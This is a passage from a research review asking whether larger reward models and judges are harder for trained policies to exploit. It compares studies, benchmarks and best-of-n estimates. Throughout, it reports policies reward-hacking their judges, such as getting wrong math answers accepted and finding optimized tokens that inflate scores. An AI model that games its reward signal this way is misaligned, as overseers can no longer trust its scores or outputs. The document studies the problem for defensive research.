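| Data, from the worst to the best of 39 public datasets | Training method | 51.6 to 73.5 |

Replacing the base model at 8B had a slightly larger effect than making the Qwen3 model 13 times as large. The choice of dataset had the largest effect, though the datasets also differ in size and some cover only one kind of task. On the curated Skywork data, a 1B model built on Gemma 3 averaged 76.3 over seven benchmarks, while a 7B model built on Qwen2.5 averaged 75.4.

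Differences like these can completely hide the effect of size. Skywork's 1.7B model beats INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an older reward model, on five of the seven benchmarks. In a comparison that mixed different series of models, this would count as evidence against a size effect. But within the Qwen3 part of the Skywork series, the average over the seven benchmarks rises with each increase in size, from 70.9 at 0.6B to 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 at 8B. The 1.7B model presumably beats the older 70B model because of its training data.

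Matching the number of preference pairs isn't enough either. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial data, performance hardly improved. An 8B model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs did better than the 70B model.

### Families in several sizes

When a developer releases one family of reward models in several sizes, many of these differences disappear. The standard Skywork-Reward-V2 models were all trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same learning rate and batch size. Their hard scores on RM-Bench rise with size in both the Qwen3 and Llama versions. The weight on style, calculated with the earlier formula for separating correctness from style, falls with size. In the Llama versions, it drops from 0.58 at 1B to 0.46 at 3B and 0.39 at 8B.

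Some differences remain even here. The 1B and 3B models start from Llama 3.2 and the 8B model from Llama 3.1, so part of the gain could come from different pretraining. The shared learning rate may also suit some sizes better than others. During development, the team used a rate four times as high for the smaller models as for the 8B ones.

Researchers studying the effect of size have the most control when they train the reward models themselves. Aouad and colleagues, in their study of data quantity, added prompts in a fixed order, used 300 comparisons per prompt, and trained every proxy for one pass. The same controls would suit a test of size.

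### Which tests improve with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger sweep, training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 72B parameters as reward models. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They used the same learning rate and batch size at every model size and trained each model on each pair once.

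Wang and colleagues measured the loss on 12 test sets. The results differed by the kind of preference:

| Kind of test | What the tests contain | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Well-written answers with false facts, or answers that miss the question | Loss falls with more data at every size, and larger models do better |
| Objective (6 sets) | Coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement at 1.5B, weak improvement on some sets at 7B, steady improvement on all six at 72B |
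| Subjective (3 sets) | Preferences of website visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No improvement with data, and little difference between 7B and 72B |

Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the subjective result. Larger models and models trained on more data relied less on length and Markdown, but the website visitors and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers with more Markdown. A reward model that gives less weight to style will disagree with these judges more often. After a statistical correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's preferences, where it remained slightly behind.

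Another possible reason is that loss depends on a reward model's confidence as well as its rankings. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its scores for the two answers always differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.51. Tripling all its scores raises the loss to 0.65 without changing the rankings. A flat or rising loss therefore doesn't prove that a model's rankings have stopped improving.

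Even within a controlled sweep, whether the larger model scores higher can depend on the test. The paper also gives accuracies for 7B and 72B models after ordinary training on three preference datasets, without the StackExchange data. Across the three datasets and three adversarial tests, the 72B model is ahead in eight of nine comparisons and level in the other, with an average lead of 3.8 points. But on RMB's harmlessness pairs, it scores 0.2 to 3.3 points lower than the 7B model with all three datasets.

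Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' vulnerability to hacking may come from too little training data. This is plausible for the kinds of flaw in their adversarial tests, but those tests use fixed sets of answers and don't include a search for text that would fool a particular model. The 72B training run also had a sudden drop in loss after about 12.6 million pairs. Another run might have had it at a different point or not at all, so a single run per size is weak evidence for a precise trend.

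### Why the size findings disagree

The table includes the main comparisons from earlier sections:

| Design | Study | Sizes | Held fixed | Measure | Result with larger reward models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed collection | *HARVE* | 0.6B–20B | Test pairs | Accuracy on known exploits | Unclear |
| Mixed collection | Bukharin and colleagues | 27B–340B | Attack method and attacker's size | Attack success judged by people | Better from 27B to 70B, then about level |
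| One family | Liu and colleagues | 0.6B–8B | Data and settings | RM-Bench hard score | Better |
| One family | Tamber and colleagues | 1B–8B | Data, prompts and search budget | Success of searched edits | No steady trend, with 3B the most robust |
| One family | Tiwari and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B | Attack and problems | Score gain from optimized tokens | Better |
| Three families, each in two or three sizes | Wang, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | 1B–8B | Policy and training problems | Wrong solutions accepted during training | Better in each family |
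| Purpose-trained | Gao and colleagues | 3M–3B | Data, policy and gold model | Gold score under optimization | Better |
| Purpose-trained | Wang and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | Data and settings | Loss on adversarial pairs | Better |
| Purpose-trained | Malik and colleagues | 8B and 70B | Data and code | RewardBench 2 average | Slightly better, mostly because of Ties |
| Purpose-trained | Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B–14B | Data, policy and gold judge | Best gold rating of the policy | Better with answer-only judges, uneven with reasoning judges |

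The results differ most clearly for Skywork's Llama models, which become steadily more accurate on RM-Bench as they get larger but not steadily more resistant to edits. Both tests involve the same data and models, so the difference must come from the measure. A larger model can make fewer errors on ordinary answers and still make errors that a search through thousands of edited versions will find.

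The attacks also differ, because Tiwari and colleagues looked for tokens that would raise the scores of several flawed solutions at once, which is harder than finding separate edits for every answer. A larger model may have fewer weaknesses that work on many answers without having fewer weaknesses overall, but this is speculation because that test included only two sizes.

In experiments that train a policy, larger reward models mostly do better, although a higher peak gold score doesn't prove that a reward model is harder to exploit. The mathematics experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* provide more direct evidence because they counted wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

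### Scalar and generative reward models

Comparisons of architectures have the same problem. Liu and colleagues collected the following scores, all for reward models built on Llama. J1 is a series of generative judges that learn to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, version 0.2 | Scalar | 64.7 | 62.9 |
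| J1 8B | Generative | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| J1 70B | Generative | 82.7 | 60.0 |

On RM-Bench, the 8B generative judge scores between two scalar models of the same size that are 28 points apart. At 70B, the generative judge leads on RM-Bench but trails on JudgeBench. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the output format, because the training data also differ.

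The JudgeBench scores may not be directly comparable either. J1 8B scored 42.0, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so it can't lose points that way.

Liu and colleagues also combined the judgments of all the language models that had helped label their training data. Together, these models scored 87.8 on JudgeBench, above the 80.0 of the standard 8B Llama scalar model, but 89.0 on RM-Bench, below its 92.8. The scalar model had learned partly from their labels, so the comparison can't show what either format achieves on its own.

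When the reward model is a prompted judge, the wording of its prompt can determine whether a policy exploits it. In *SELF REWARDING SELF IMPROVING*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy to combine given numbers into a target number, with another copy of the same 7B model as the judge. They tried four judge prompts. The policy found ways to get wrong answers accepted with three of them, but with the most explicit prompt it improved about as much as it did when a program checked its answers.

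Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o was less sensitive to the prompt and more resistant to reward hacking. But GPT-4o came from a different developer and was used with a different policy on calculus problems, so the result is weak evidence that size made it more resistant. It is still a good reason to try a stronger judge.

### Answer-only and reasoning judges

The experiments by Raychev and colleagues come closer to a controlled test because their answer-only and reasoning judges had the same base models and labels. However, the judges differed in training method as well as format.

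The training method alone can make a large difference. A 4B reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after it learned to imitate the reasoning of a 32B model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. All three versions write out their reasoning, so the output format can't explain the difference.

They also trained policies with 4B judges that had received no extra training and differed only in format, reasoning or answer-only. The reasoning judge's policy had the higher best gold rating, 542 compared with 476. With trained judges, the answer-only judge's policy had the higher rating, 961 compared with 803. This would suggest that the training method, not reasoning, explains the answer-only judges' advantage, but the evidence is thin because each figure is the peak of a single run.

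Changing how much a single model reasons is a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues report that o3-mini scored 74.8 on JudgeBench with low reasoning effort, 81.9 with medium and 86.2 with high. More reasoning helped this model identify correct answers, but the test does not show whether it would also make the model harder for a policy to exploit.

### Outcome and process reward models

The evidence on whether scoring each step makes a reward model safer is even weaker. Kim and colleagues included both scalar and process reward models in their mathematics experiments, but the models also differed in base model and training data. Tiwari and colleagues exploited process reward models but did not train equivalent outcome reward models for comparison.

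To compare outcome and process reward models fairly, researchers would have to decide what "the same data" means. If 10,000 solutions have eight steps each, the outcome model learns from 10,000 labels and the process model from 80,000. Researchers could train both on the same solutions, which gives the process model more information, or spend the same amount on labeling for each, which gives the process model fewer solutions.

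They would also have to separate the step scores from the rule that combines them. Suppose a process reward model wrongly gives 2% of correct steps a low score, and a solution's total is its lowest step score. A correct ten-step solution then has an 18% chance of a low score, compared with 2% for a one-step answer. Optimization would therefore favor short answers, as in the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues observed with Qwen's model. Averaging the step scores would reduce this incentive, but a policy could then offset a wrong step with many easy ones.

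### When the policy grows too

Most experiments on reward-model size use the same policy and optimization budget for every reward model. In practice, a developer who can afford a larger reward model often also has a stronger policy and more compute to optimize it.

Best-of-n shows why this matters. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers has a flaw that the reward model overrates, the chance of selecting a flawed answer is approximately $1-e^{-pn}$. Suppose that $p$ falls with the reward model's size $S$ in proportion to $S^{-a}$, and that developers increase $n$ in proportion to $S^c$. Then

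$$pn \propto S^{\,c-a},$$

so exploitation becomes rarer with size only if $a$ is greater than $c$. For example, doubling the reward model's size might reduce $p$ from 0.5% to 0.25%. At n = 64, the chance of a flawed answer would fall from 27% to 15%. But if n also doubled to 128, the chance would return to 27%. An experiment with a fixed budget can estimate $a$, but it gives no information about $c$.

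The effect of a stronger policy is harder to predict than the effect of a larger n. A stronger policy may make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be more convincing, and it may learn to repeat a successful exploit sooner. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models will improve at exploiting judges faster than judges improve at detecting it.

Few experiments make both the policy and the reward model larger. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, where the policy is also its own implicit reward model, and found that larger models overoptimized less. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge took longer to reach the same level of exploitation than a 0.5B policy with a 3B judge. Both results are encouraging, but they cover only small models.

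Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size with a 4B policy and the policy's size with a 4B judge, so no run made both larger than 4B. Their fitted formula adds the two effects separately, which assumes that a larger judge helps every policy equally. Two of their comparisons suggest that this may be wrong. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge reached a gold rating of 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, reaching 1,488 compared with 1,402. These are single runs, but they suggest that the best split of parameters between policy and judge depends on the kind of judge.

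*WorldPM* shows how easily the effect of reward-model size can be confused with the effect of policy size. With reward models trained on one preference dataset, best-of-64 selection scored 65.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chatbot answers, using the 7B reward model and 88.5 using the 72B one. But the 7B reward model chose among answers from a 7B policy, and the 72B reward model chose among answers from a 72B policy, so most of the gain could come from better answers. In another test, both reward models selected from 256 answers by the same 7B policy. The 72B reward model still did better on Arena Hard, which is much stronger evidence that its size helped.

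### The evidence each claim needs

The claims below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest to support:

| Claim | Design it needs |
| --- | --- |
| This reward model fails this test | Enough items for a useful confidence interval, with labels that people have checked |
| Model A does better than model B on this test | The same items for both models and a paired test |
| Larger models in this collection do better | Many models from different families and a confidence interval for the correlation, which still can't show that size is the cause |
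| Model A is harder to exploit than model B with this policy | The same starting policy, algorithm and range of KL divergences, repeated policy runs, and a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward models' errors |
| With this recipe, larger models do better on this test | The same base family and data, equally careful tuning at each size, and several training runs per size |
| With this recipe, larger models are harder to exploit | Several reward models trained at each size, with policies optimized against each of them over a range of budgets |
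| Reasoning or step-by-step scoring makes reward models harder to exploit | The same base models and source data, every format combined with every suitable training method, and policies optimized against the results |
| Size reduces exploitability | The same result in several families and with several datasets, attacks and optimizers, including experiments where the policy and budget also grow |

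Testing the last claim would take a lot of compute. Even with only one dataset and one optimizer, a test covering three families, three reward-model sizes, three policy sizes and three training runs of each reward model would need 81 policy runs.
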